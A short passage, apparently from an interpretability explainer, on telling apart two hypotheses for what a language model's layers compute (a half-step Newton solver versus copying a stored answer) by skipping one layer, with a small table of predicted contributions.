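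Newton's method with half-length steps would do that, but gradient descent with a fixed step size would not. Each Newton step covers half the remaining distance to the least-squares solution, so the method's predictions match the model's exactly at all three layers. Collecting more prompts or comparing more error curves would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong algorithm.

Skipping the second of the three layers separates them. The numbers are fractions of the correct prediction:

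| | Third layer adds, normally | Third layer adds, second skipped | Error left, second skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's method, half steps | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Copying a stored answer | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

In the solver, the third layer makes up for part of the missing step because it works from the remaining error. In the copying model, the third layer adds the same amount as before, which is closer to what Csordás and colleagues saw in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.
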